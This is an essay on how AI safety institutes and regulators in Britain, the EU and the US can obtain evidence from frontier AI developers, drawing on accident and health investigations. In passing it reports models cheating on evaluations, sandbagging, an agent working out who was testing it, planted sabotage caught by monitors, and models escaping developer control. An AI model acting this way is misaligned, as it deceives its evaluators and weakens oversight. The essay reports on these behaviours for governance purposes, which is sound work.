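An institute can make its findings more credible by publishing its methods. AISI has released its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Outsiders can look for mistakes in the code and run it on models they have. They also need at least a sample of the records of what the model did. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, says that when an AI agent books a flight, for example, a tester who checks only the final booking may miss a huge mistake along the way. An institute should not publish everything, however, because developers can train their models on public test questions.

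Replication by a second body is a better check, if that body works separately. AISI and CAISI have tested several models together, most recently Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Joint tests save work and let each team question the other, but both teams may rely on the same mistaken assumption or faulty software. Their findings would be more convincing if each institute designed its own tests and committed to its results before seeing the other's. Even then, a developer could prevent replication by refusing both institutes.

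Developers of open-weight models can't refuse testing after release, so critics of AISI could repeat its work on such a model and publish any different results. If independent groups kept getting the same results as AISI on open models, that would be a good reason to trust the same methods on closed ones. But it wouldn't support findings about the parts of a company's safety system that aren't released with the weights, such as monitoring of customers or staff.

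Incidents also provide evidence, partly because the victims have their own records. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. The government reviewed the incident and called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. In November it proposed requiring frontier AI companies to report incidents rapidly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm notes that the announcement didn't include limits on how the government could use those reports, so companies might fear giving evidence against themselves. Incident data also arrive only after something has gone wrong, and a model with few reported incidents may simply have few users.

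Whistleblowers can explain why a company refused a test, or reveal that it switched off a safeguard it had described to the testers. California's AI law already protects some of them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that American legislators from both parties might support wider protection, though he is less sure of this than of their support for measures against model theft. Protection is worth having, but a standard can't depend on an employee noticing a problem and being brave enough to report it. Whistleblowers may also misunderstand what they saw, so an institute would need another way to check their claims.

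### A public register of requests and refusals

An easier remedy would be for AISI to publish its requests to developers and their responses. For each model, a register could list the date of the request, the kind of access AISI wanted, what the developer provided and when, and the reason for any refusal. Without these details, a developer that offered only the public interface two days before release could claim to have cooperated.

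Recording why each model was withheld would recover most of the information lost through a government order. In the earlier example of such an order, testers don't receive 672 models, 24% of which are flawed. A register would separate the 600 models that the government withheld from the 72 that developers withheld by choice. Of the first group, 20% would be flawed, the same rate as for all models, compared with 56% of the second. This works only if the recorded reasons are true, so AISI should also record whether the government confirms that it gave the order.

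Published results can mislead readers who have no complete list of the tests, as happened in medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared published trials with the US drug regulator's files, which covered 74 trials, including unpublished ones. In the journals, 94% of trials appeared positive, but the regulator judged only 51% of the 74 positive. The researchers could measure this gap because companies had to register the trials with the regulator beforehand. Nobody can measure such a gap for frontier AI while AISI's requests are secret.

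A register would probably also change developers' behaviour. If refusals are public and customers or ministers react to them, a developer with a sound model has more reason to accept testing, and the remaining refusals look more suspicious. This would restore some of the pressure Grossman and Milgrom describe without any power to compel access. At present, publicity can be uneven. It was public knowledge that Google DeepMind had shared Gemini 3, but the minister wouldn't tell Parliament whether its competitors had shared their models.

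Developers could object that a register would reveal unreleased products, but AISI could avoid this by publishing each entry on the day of release. A more serious objection is that some developers might stop making agreements with AISI if every disagreement became public. This is a reason to introduce the register for all developers at once, so that no company can avoid embarrassment by withdrawing on its own. De Zoete's letter about Mythos 5.1 suggests that plainly stating a refusal needn't do much damage, since AISI had put one on the record and was still talking to Anthropic daily, according to ITPro. AISI might also ask for less to keep its refusal rate low. To guard against this, it could publish a standard list of what it asks for and explain any omission.

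### Which claims need which evidence?

Even with a register, some findings would deserve more belief than others.

| Claim | Can voluntary access support it? | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| This model can do a dangerous task | Yes | The model may have cheated |
| Testers can break its safeguards | Yes | The developer may have repaired them since |
| Model A did better than model B on this test | Yes, if conditions were the same | Testers may have had different versions |
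| This model cannot do the task | Only weakly | Better access or more effort might reveal the ability |
| Most frontier models are safe | No | Developers may have withheld the worst ones |
| A company's internal controls work | No | The company chooses which controls and records to show |

A finding that a model can do something is credible even when developers can refuse testing, because one genuine success is enough to establish it. AISI watched Mythos Preview take over a practice network, and that result holds however many other models developers had withheld. Testers should still read the record of the attempt, given how often AISI has found cheating. A company may benefit commercially from a reputation for powerful models, so its own demonstrations deserve more suspicion than a success that government testers produced themselves.

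The credibility of a claim that a model can't do something depends heavily on how good the test was. In the earlier example without an order, developers submitted 820 models, of which 100 were flawed. Assuming the test never raises a false alarm, testers with enough access to catch 80% of flaws miss 20 flawed models and clear 740 in total, so 2.7% of the cleared models are flawed. If they have only the public interface and catch 30%, the share rises to 8.9%. Any flaw they find is real in both cases, because the test raises no false alarms.

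Testers can miss an ability because their computing budget is too small or because the model deliberately underperforms, which is called *sandbagging*. AISI has studied ten methods for detecting sandbagging. In one experiment, an AI agent inside AISI's closed test environment worked out the institute's name and reconstructed some of its research activities, so a model may well be able to recognise who is testing it. A developer could also supply a weaker version than the one it later releases. Testers who could compel evidence still couldn't prove that a model lacks an ability, but they could check which version they had been given and use the best access available.

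Claims about a company's internal controls are the hardest to support when the evidence depends on the company's agreement. AISI has tested the monitors that some frontier companies use internally. If a monitor caught 95 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage, that would be useful evidence about the monitor, but AISI would still need to know whether the company runs it on every agent, whether staff read the alerts, and what managers do when an alert would delay a release. The answers are in logs, messages and employees' memories. A company could volunteer all of these, but it would decide which logs to hand over and which employees to make available, and AISI would have no reliable way to find out what was missing.

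## What do powers to compel evidence add, and who should hold them?

If AISI could legally demand a company's logs and question its employees, the company would no longer decide which logs and employees AISI saw. Governments have given such powers to different kinds of bodies. American accident investigators can demand evidence but can't make rules. In the EU, the Commission can demand evidence from AI developers, and the Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to do so. In Britain, nobody can make a developer submit a frontier model for testing before release, and MPs and ministers disagree about whether to change this.

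### Accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil air accidents and the more serious accidents on railways, roads and pipelines and at sea. In the 1970s Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation so that it could criticise the department's safety rules. Its investigators can enter an accident site, take wreckage and recordings, and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify. If somebody ignores a subpoena, the board can ask a federal court to enforce it. But the board can't fine an airline, ground an aircraft or write a safety rule. In aviation, those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration.

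The board makes recommendations instead. When it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply within 90 days, say whether the department will carry out all, part or none of it, and give reasons for any refusal. The public can read the replies. The board also sends recommendations to companies and state governments, but they don't have to reply within 90 days.

The board says recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body that can't make anyone act, but the board itself judges whether a response is acceptable, and it may avoid making recommendations that it expects nobody to follow. The figure also doesn't show how long adoption can take. Since a crash in Connecticut in 1969, the board has wanted automatic systems that stop trains before they collide. Congress required them on many main lines in 2008, a month after a collision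 near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. The board's power to compel evidence helped it show why trains crashed, but it had no power to make the railways pay for the remedy.

A subpoena can't obtain records that were never made, as a more recent case shows. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the board wanted to know who had worked on it at the factory. Two months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing still had not supplied the names of all 25 people on the relevant team. Boeing supplied the names soon after she complained in public. But investigators never received a record of the panel's removal, apparently because nobody at Boeing had made one. A power to compel evidence from AI developers would have the same weakness unless the law also required them to keep specific records,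 such as logs of what their agents did during training.

The US National Transportation Safety Board relies on cooperation as well as compulsion. It has only about 400 staff, so it invites manufacturers and airlines to lend engineers to its investigations. In June 2024, after Boeing gave reporters details of the 737 investigation, the board cut off the company's access to investigative information and said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at a hearing. Boeing still kept its formal role in the investigation. Manufacturers have worked with the board for decades even though it can subpoena them, which is fairly good evidence that compulsion needn't end cooperation.

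Two features of accident investigation make this easier. The board doesn't punish anyone, and the law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Everybody also knows when a crash has happened, whereas an AI company may be the only one that knows about an escape or near miss inside its own network. A power to demand documents would be of little use to investigators of AI incidents unless companies first had a duty to report them.

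### What changed for England's health investigators

In England's health service, we can compare safety investigations before and after investigators gained powers to compel evidence. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch started work in April 2017 under directions from the health secretary, without those powers. Its first head had run Britain's air accident investigations, and he wanted to explain failures in care without blaming individuals. Even without powers to compel evidence, the branch completed thousands of investigations into harm during childbirth, as well as national studies of other risks.

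In October 2023 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body replaced the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch. The new body can enter premises, take documents and equipment, and require people to answer questions, and anyone who obstructs it without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. Organisations that receive its recommendations must reply in writing by a deadline. The law also normally bars investigators from passing on what people tell them, and most outsiders who want that material need a High Court order. The old branch had promised confidentiality too, but without an Act of Parliament it couldn't guarantee that a court would respect that promise.

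It is hard to tell how much the evidence powers contributed. Parliament introduced them together with legal independence, the protection for witnesses and the duty to reply, and the childbirth investigations moved to another organisation on the same day. Comparing the number of reports before and after October 2023 would therefore be little help in judging the effect of any one change.

Clearer evidence comes from an inquiry into the deaths of mental-health patients in Essex, which began in 2021 without power to compel witnesses. In early 2023 its chair disclosed that the inquiry had written to about 14,000 current and former staff and only 11 had agreed to attend an evidence session. Most of the 14,000 presumably knew nothing about the deaths, but the inquiry was plainly not hearing from enough of those who did. The government gave it legal powers later that year. Hospital managers who welcome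 investigators can't guarantee that staff will talk to the investigators, and the same is probably true of managers at AI companies.

In 2025 a government review recommended moving the health investigators into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals and can prosecute them. Ministers accepted the recommendation. The merger should reduce duplication, but a nurse may speak less freely to an investigator whose colleagues can prosecute her employer, even if the law stops the two groups from sharing notes. People who want to keep AISI separate from any AI regulator have a similar worry.

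### Europe's route from a warning to a fine

The EU panel can't demand anything from a developer, but it can start a process that may lead to a demand. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission may then use its investigative powers, but doesn't have to.

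The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members, to support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to open an investigation or close the alert, but if it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it receives the answer. The voting rule is a choice about inductive risk. If exactly half the panel believed that a model was dangerous, the panel couldn't send an alert. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms, but each one would take up two weeks of the AI Office's work without removing a model from the market.

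Article 91 of the Act gives the panel a separate way to obtain documents it needs for its ordinary work. The member leading a task must get the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and show that the task is impossible without the information. The AI Office weighs this need against the developer's trade secrets, again within two weeks. If it agrees, the Commission can send the developer a request. Only the lead member and two colleagues may see the reply, and only for a limited time.

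The AI Office must give the panel its reasons if it refuses to request documents, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. Reasons seem more important for alerts, which concern possible dangers and need the support of more panel members.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. The Commission can demand access through the developer's interface or more directly, including to source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. These experts may include panel members, but the Commission must check whether the appointment would compromise their current work for the panel and, if so, take them off that work.

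Mondaq describes a power to interview people and inspect premises that applies to certain AI systems, such as those a developer builds on its own model. Articles 91 and 92 contain no equivalent for the model itself, so the AI Office might be able to question engineers about a chatbot but have to rely on documents and tests for the model underneath it.

A developer that ignores a binding request, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

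Fines of this size should deter open refusal more than quiet omission. Suppose an honest answer would force the €20 billion company to delay a release, at a cost of €200 million. If the company openly refuses to answer, the Commission will notice, and the company risks a fine of up to €600 million. If it omits one damaging log from the thousands it hands over and thinks the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected fine is at most €60 million, so a company that cared only about money would omit the log. An evidence power therefore works best alongside whistleblowers and incident reports, which raise the chance of discovery. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, which might cost the company far more than the fine.

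The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests, in two groups. The first group covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second group went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. In the second group at least, the Commission was compelling companies that had ignored an informal approach.

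The unit responsible for the most advanced models had 37 officials when the powers took effect, according to the Croatian news site tportal, which drew on reporting by Politico. It had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its new head has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, although the official who leads its safety work came from Google. AISI has nearly three times as many staff, but no power to compel anything. Jimmy Farrell of the policy organisation Pour Demain argues that the Commission needs to offer competitive pay and secure contracts to attract people who can supervise AI companies.

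By early December the Commission did not appear to have announced a qualified alert or an evaluation under Article 92, even though the panel had held a special meeting in October on models that had escaped their developers' control. This is not very surprising, since the powers had begun only four months earlier and some of the work may be confidential. But it means nobody outside the Commission knows yet whether the panel's warnings will lead to tests, or whether an American developer will hand over a model if the Commission demands it.

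### The British dispute over AISI

SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that a British government promised binding rules for the most powerful models and a statutory footing for AISI, to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers. This would have given AISI a basis in law, but not necessarily the power to compel evidence. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use.

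Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the fullest defence of voluntary testing on 8 July 2026, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He argued that the result mattered more than the method. He knew of no country outside the United States with a law giving it access to models before release. Yet he said Britain was the only country outside the United States testing unreleased closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, because AISI was good at it. He said anyone who wanted to replace this arrangement should show that the alternative would do better, but he did not rule out legislation.

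Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, replied that the access was more limited than it sounded. He said AISI had been unable to verify the safeguards in the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail.

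Narayan's first fact soon became much less persuasive, because the EU's powers took effect 25 days later. His second also proved fragile. He had himself called Britain's ability to get models "very tenuous", and within three months AISI had lost access to some of them and regained it. Maynard's examples concern time and versions. A law could specify both, for instance by requiring developers to supply the final version 30 days before release. But developers would then have to wait 30 days to release a finished model, so a power to demand evidence on a timetable also gives its holder a modest power to delay releases.

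A power to compel evidence wouldn't have helped in every case. In a Lords exchange in June 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a peer pointed out that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. AISI already had the evidence in this case, and the peer wanted it to be able to delay or prevent a launch.

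The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists access to models and the power to stop them as separate gaps in British law. In November 2026 it proposed that ministers decide which risks are acceptable, AISI provide evidence and a new regulator enforce the limits. According to the Society for Computers & Law, developers of high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims, give independent evaluators meaningful access and submit to a new assessment when a model's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. The regulator could also suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

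Other proposals differ mainly in who would hold the power. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access for testing and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI would make AISI the regulator. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants one statutory body to oversee AI companies generally, with power to impose sanctions, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, opposes any single AI regulator and would leave regulation to existing regulators, although he praised AISI in the same speech, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

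In 2024, the Tony Blair Institute made the best-known case for keeping AISI out of enforcement. It compared AISI with America's NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which people trust for their measurements partly because they don't regulate anyone. The institute wanted a law to make AISI independent of ministers, and it wanted AISI to report publicly on whether developers were meeting their obligations. It suggested that ministers could use AISI's evidence to impose penalties until a regulator existed. Contributors to its paper included staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, who had an interest in the question, although the institute noted that they did not necessarily endorse every point.

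Separating AISI from the regulator would solve only part of the problem. If the regulator can fine a company for what AISI finds, the company's lawyers will treat AISI's testers much like inspectors, whoever employs them. A developer's main concern is how others may use the evidence. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary committee has proposed barring regulators from using certain information that companies were forced to disclose about possible unauthorised activity to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. A British law could protect some of AISI's evidence in a similar way, with an exception for serious danger to the public.

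There is also a practical argument for putting everything in one body. A separate regulator would need people who could understand AISI's results and argue with a developer's engineers, and the EU's difficulties suggest they would be hard to recruit. But if AISI could ban a model, it would have to weigh the danger against jobs, investment and relations with Washington. Readers of its test results might then wonder whether it had chosen an easier test to avoid a politically awkward ban. The example of the accident investigators suggests a compromise, in which AISI could demand evidence but only the regulator could act on it. AISI would still be somewhat more threatening to developers than it is now, but it wouldn't have to decide how much danger to accept.

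Ministers have not adopted any of these plans. In October they proposed powers for the government itself in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Commentators disagree about the bill's scope. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, but 10 Downing Street described AISI's help with evaluations as an offer from him to companies.

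### Would compulsion cost cooperation?

The main argument against a power to compel evidence is that developers would cooperate less with AISI if the law forced them to cooperate. Voluntary testing has already produced results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. A developer's engineers can also point testers to a suspicious result or explain why a test isn't working. A law couldn't easily require that kind of help, even if it required the company to supply the model.

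The earlier example of 1,000 models, 200 of them seriously flawed, shows how large this effect would have to be. Developers withheld half of the flawed models, so testers saw 100 and, with good access, caught 80. If a law made developers submit every model, testers would see all 200 flawed ones.

| Arrangement | Flawed models tested | Share that testers catch | Flawed models found |
|---|---|---|---|
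| Voluntary, good access | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Compulsory, equally good access | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| Compulsory, public interface only | 200 | 30% | 60 |

In this example, compulsion helps testers find more flawed models as long as they still catch more than 40% of the flawed models they test. Resentful developers would therefore have to halve the testers' success rate before the law did more harm than good. A badly written law might let them do this if it required "access" without defining it and companies offered only the public interface. A law that required access to versions without safeguards, and enough time to test them, would reduce this danger.

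The answer also depends on how many models developers would submit without a law. Narayan told MPs that AISI had tested all the recent core models from the three companies he named. If developers voluntarily submit 95% of flawed models and testers catch 80% of those, they catch 76% of all flawed models. Compulsion helps only if testers still catch more than 76%, so even a small loss of goodwill would outweigh the gain. His argument was reasonable while access was nearly complete, but it weakens each time a developer withholds a model.

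The evidence on how developers would react to such powers is mixed. Accident investigation suggests that companies keep cooperating under the threat of a subpoena. But RUSI observes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator, which suggests that powers to compel evidence may discourage cooperation, at least on access beyond what the law requires. Developers also compete, so one that shares a model voluntarily may lose time to a rival that doesn't. Requiring all developers to share models would remove this disadvantage and might make the more careful companies easier to work with.

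Leading developers now publicly support some compulsion. OpenAI has called for mandatory safety requirements and independent assessments, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation with testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Either company would find it awkward to stop cooperating with a government for following this advice. But they have commercial reasons for their support, and TechRadar notes that rich companies can absorb the cost of independent testing more easily than smaller ones. A company that wants rules from its own government may still object when a foreign government asks for its unreleased models.

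### American bills

A US federal law could settle much of this, because most of the leading developers are American. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. It would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's law. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a system and give the department what it requested, which could include code, training data and model weights. A developer that released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

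This would be a much stronger power to compel evidence than anything AISI or CAISI has. But under the bill as introduced, release would depend on taking part in the programme, not on passing a test. The department would gather evidence and advise Congress on permanent rules, so elected politicians would still have to decide how much risk to accept. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

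California is moving faster. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems, and another that creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. On 18 November 2026 he published recommendations that would go further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature has not yet passed these proposals.

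Under the Californian approach, private evaluators would do much of the work that AISI does in Britain. The state would get more testers than it could hire itself. But if developers choose and pay the evaluators, one that finds too many problems may lose its next contract, just as an institute that relies on goodwill may lose access to the next model. The standards for evaluators' independence will therefore matter as much as the legal requirement to be tested. Australia's parliamentary committee goes further. It wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to systems and activities, which would let them notice things that no outsider would think to request.

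California can reach OpenAI, Anthropic and Google directly because all three have their headquarters there, but the federal government may object. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He can't override a state law by executive order, but a court or Congress could.

### When the developer's own government objects

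A British law would face a bigger obstacle because, according to the Commons committee, most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. This slightly overstates the problem. Britain can make foreign companies follow its rules when they sell models there, just as the EU's Act covers American developers that sell in Europe. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Britain could fine a company's local business or stop it from selling a model to British customers.

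That threat is only as strong as the company's wish to stay in the British market. It also does little about many of the dangers AISI studies, since a criminal abroad could use a model that was illegal in Britain to attack a British hospital. The Tony Blair Institute similarly warned in 2024 that only slowing or restricting a model's release in Britain does little for safety. Narayan told MPs, "We cannot stop those models", and argued that Britain should prepare to withstand attacks as well as test models.

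A conflict between governments would be harder still. In June 2026 the American commerce secretary told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, which would have included access for AISI's testers. If a British regulator had ordered Anthropic to hand over the same models that week, the company would have had to break one country's law or the other's. It would almost certainly have obeyed the American government, which can restrict its exports and has authority over the country where most of its staff and customers are. A British power to compel evidence might therefore have made no difference in this dispute, even though the dispute did more than any other to strengthen the case for one.

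The EU is a larger market and has more leverage, but the US can still put pressure on it. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google almost €3 billion over its advertising business, and President Trump threatened trade measures in response. The AI Office's first requests were for information, which is much less sensitive than an unreleased model with its safeguards off. If the Commission demands such a model while the White House wants it kept from foreigners, European officials will have to decide whether testing it is worth a trade dispute.

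Governments could get round the problem by relying on each other's tests. The Australian committee suggests that companies training models abroad could meet its requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. An American institute might test a model that the US government won't let foreigners access, then send the results to allies. This would work only if the allies could check how the test was done, and CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its research. A British law could still help in ordinary cases, where a developer is reluctant only for commercial reasons. If the US government objects, AISI's access will depend on diplomacy, whether or not Parliament passes a law.

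## How should an advisory body on frontier AI be designed?

A government that can't make an American developer hand over a model can still decide who assesses the models it does receive, who can dismiss the assessors, and whether ministers must respond to them. The EU Scientific Panel is the most useful example because the Commission has published rules on most of these points and the panel has worked under them for six months.

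### What the body is for

A broad mandate makes it harder for a sponsor to keep an advisory body's experts away from an awkward subject, as the British government did with bias when it renamed AISI. António Guterres told the UN panel at its first meeting that its mandate was "intentionally broad", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. But the panel's 40 members can't study the economy, human rights and cyberattacks in much depth.

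The EU panel has a narrower mandate, set by the AI Act. Its members advise on general-purpose models and help the national authorities that enforce the Act. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, in November 2026 the members were still deciding the scope of their first work, on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

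A body on frontier AI should probably have a narrow mandate, as long as its members can add risks that officials have missed. The mandate should leave ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable and to set the risk-assessment policy beforehand. It should also exclude promoting the country's own AI industry, since that kind of double role did so much damage over BSE.

### National quotas

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members for two years and can renew their terms. Under the European Commission's 2025 regulation, at least four-fifths of them, or 48, must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those 30 countries should have at least one member and can't have more than three. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one whose gender is under-represented.

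Zenner (2025) objects to these quotas in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, explains that national governments obtained the quotas because the Commission needed their approval for the regulation. He doubts that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus all have someone ready for the work. He says earlier European expert groups consisted of generalists who were too far from the technology. He would choose people from any country who have hands-on knowledge of frontier models, including researchers in their 20s and 30s.

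The official case for quotas is that they bring in diverse perspectives and represent countries fairly. A practical argument is that national authorities can ask the panel for help with their own enforcement, and may find it easier to work with a member who knows their country. Governments may also accept a costly decision about a model more readily if the experts behind it don't all come from three or four countries.

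The quotas seem to have done only modest harm so far. In the European Commission's list, updated on 5 November 2026, 49 members come from the 30 countries. Liechtenstein has none, which the regulation allows if a country has no suitable applicant or if the panel would otherwise lack expertise. The 11 members from elsewhere include Yoshua Bengio and former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. But the maximum from elsewhere is 12, so without quotas the Commission might well have appointed more North Americans and Britons. Outsiders can't tell who narrowly missed out, because the Commission doesn't have to publish its reserve list of qualified applicants.

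A national body has little reason to copy this rule. The EU needed 60 seats partly to make room for 30 countries, and a group that large is slow to convene and has difficulty reaching a majority.

### Experience and independence

Members of the European Commission's scientific panel can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also required applicants to declare relevant jobs, consultancy and research funding from the past five years, and their close relatives' interests. They had to declare any investment of more than €10,000 in a company with an interest in the panel's work, so someone with €9,000 in each of five AI companies would not have to list any of the €45,000 under that heading. The Commission publishes members' declarations. It can reject an applicant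 who has a conflict of interest, or appoint them and keep them out of particular discussions and votes.

The rules set no waiting period, so a researcher could leave an AI developer the day before applying and return the day after the term ends. A long ban would prevent this but would also exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. After two years away, a researcher has inside knowledge only of models that the developer has probably replaced several times.

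The Commission faces the same problem with its contractors. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reported that it had hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human control. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Developers have let METR test their models, which is partly why it is good at this work and also a reason to worry about its independence.

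Zenner thinks ties to industry are acceptable if a decent number of members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. That is reasonable when all 60 members vote, but a rapporteur and two contributors lead most tasks. If 20 of the 60 had recent ties to a developer and the Commission picked teams of three at random, about a quarter of the teams would have a majority with ties. The Commission must consider conflicts when it chooses a team, and it should look for balance in each team as well as in the whole panel.

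A sensible rule would let someone who recently left a developer explain how the company works, but not lead or vote on an assessment of its models. Members should also sell their shares in developers. Companies still need a way to present their views, and the EU has given them a separate one in the AI Act's Advisory Forum. Its 174 members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*.

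Experts can have other interests too. The panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, is chief executive of The Future Society, a policy organisation, according to El Cronista's *UN*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the organisation signed an open letter in November urging EU leaders to enforce the AI Act fully, including with fines and the removal of models from the market. An alert from the panel could start that enforcement process. A developer facing an alert would certainly raise Moës's position, though it doesn't show that he would misread the evidence, and applicants had to declare such positions.

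The rules deal less with independence from the Commission. The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* that the AI Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. The November list still included him as a panel member. He may help the panel and the office understand each other, but someone who works for the office is badly placed to criticise it as an outsider.

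### When ministers dismiss their advisers

In October 2009 the British home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt, a psychiatrist, as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Nutt had argued in a published lecture that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and had criticised ministers for tightening the law on cannabis against the council's advice. Johnson wrote that Nutt "cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy".

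Five other members resigned within two weeks, and Nutt set up a rival committee of scientists. In 2010 the government published principles in which it promised advisers academic freedom and freedom from political interference. It also told advisers and ministers not to undermine "mutual trust", a requirement that critics feared could justify another dismissal. Neither the council's founding law nor ministers' legal duty to consult it protected its chair from dismissal.

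The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., went further on 9 June 2025, when he removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends who should receive which vaccines. He said that conflicts of interest had destroyed public trust in the committee. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom had criticised vaccines. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending that every newborn receive the hepatitis B vaccine. By then medical societies and groups of states had begun to issue their own vaccine recommendations, so doctors no longer had one set of advice to follow.

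Kennedy's stated reason shows how a minister can cite conflicts of interest to remove people whose views he dislikes. AI bodies face this risk too, because many experts have worked with developers. An independent person should therefore check any alleged conflict before a minister can act on it.

The European Commission itself decides whether a panel member has broken the rules on independence or confidentiality. The call for applicants also lets it dismiss members on the vague ground that they are "no longer capable of contributing effectively". All 60 terms end together in 2028, when the Commission could replace everybody without dismissing anyone. If a quarter of the terms ended each year, a new government would need three rounds of appointments to choose a majority. Staggered terms wouldn't have stopped Kennedy, though, so the law also has to limit the grounds for removal. Sharing the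 power of appointment is another safeguard. The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland jointly appoint the Climate Change Committee, so no single minister can replace its members.

### Money and the choice of questions

If an advisory body can only answer officials' questions, officials can avoid inconvenient advice by not asking for it. The EU regulation guards against this by letting panel members prepare an alert, or do other work, on their own initiative. The EU's ethics advisers have a similar right, as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* explains.

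The Commission pays panel members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. An expert who documents a danger the office hasn't asked about gets travel expenses at most. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly run the panel's secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its own rules of procedure. In November the Commission invited members to suggest topics "for discussion with the AI Office". A determined expert can still pursue other questions, but these arrangements make the office's own questions much easier to work on.

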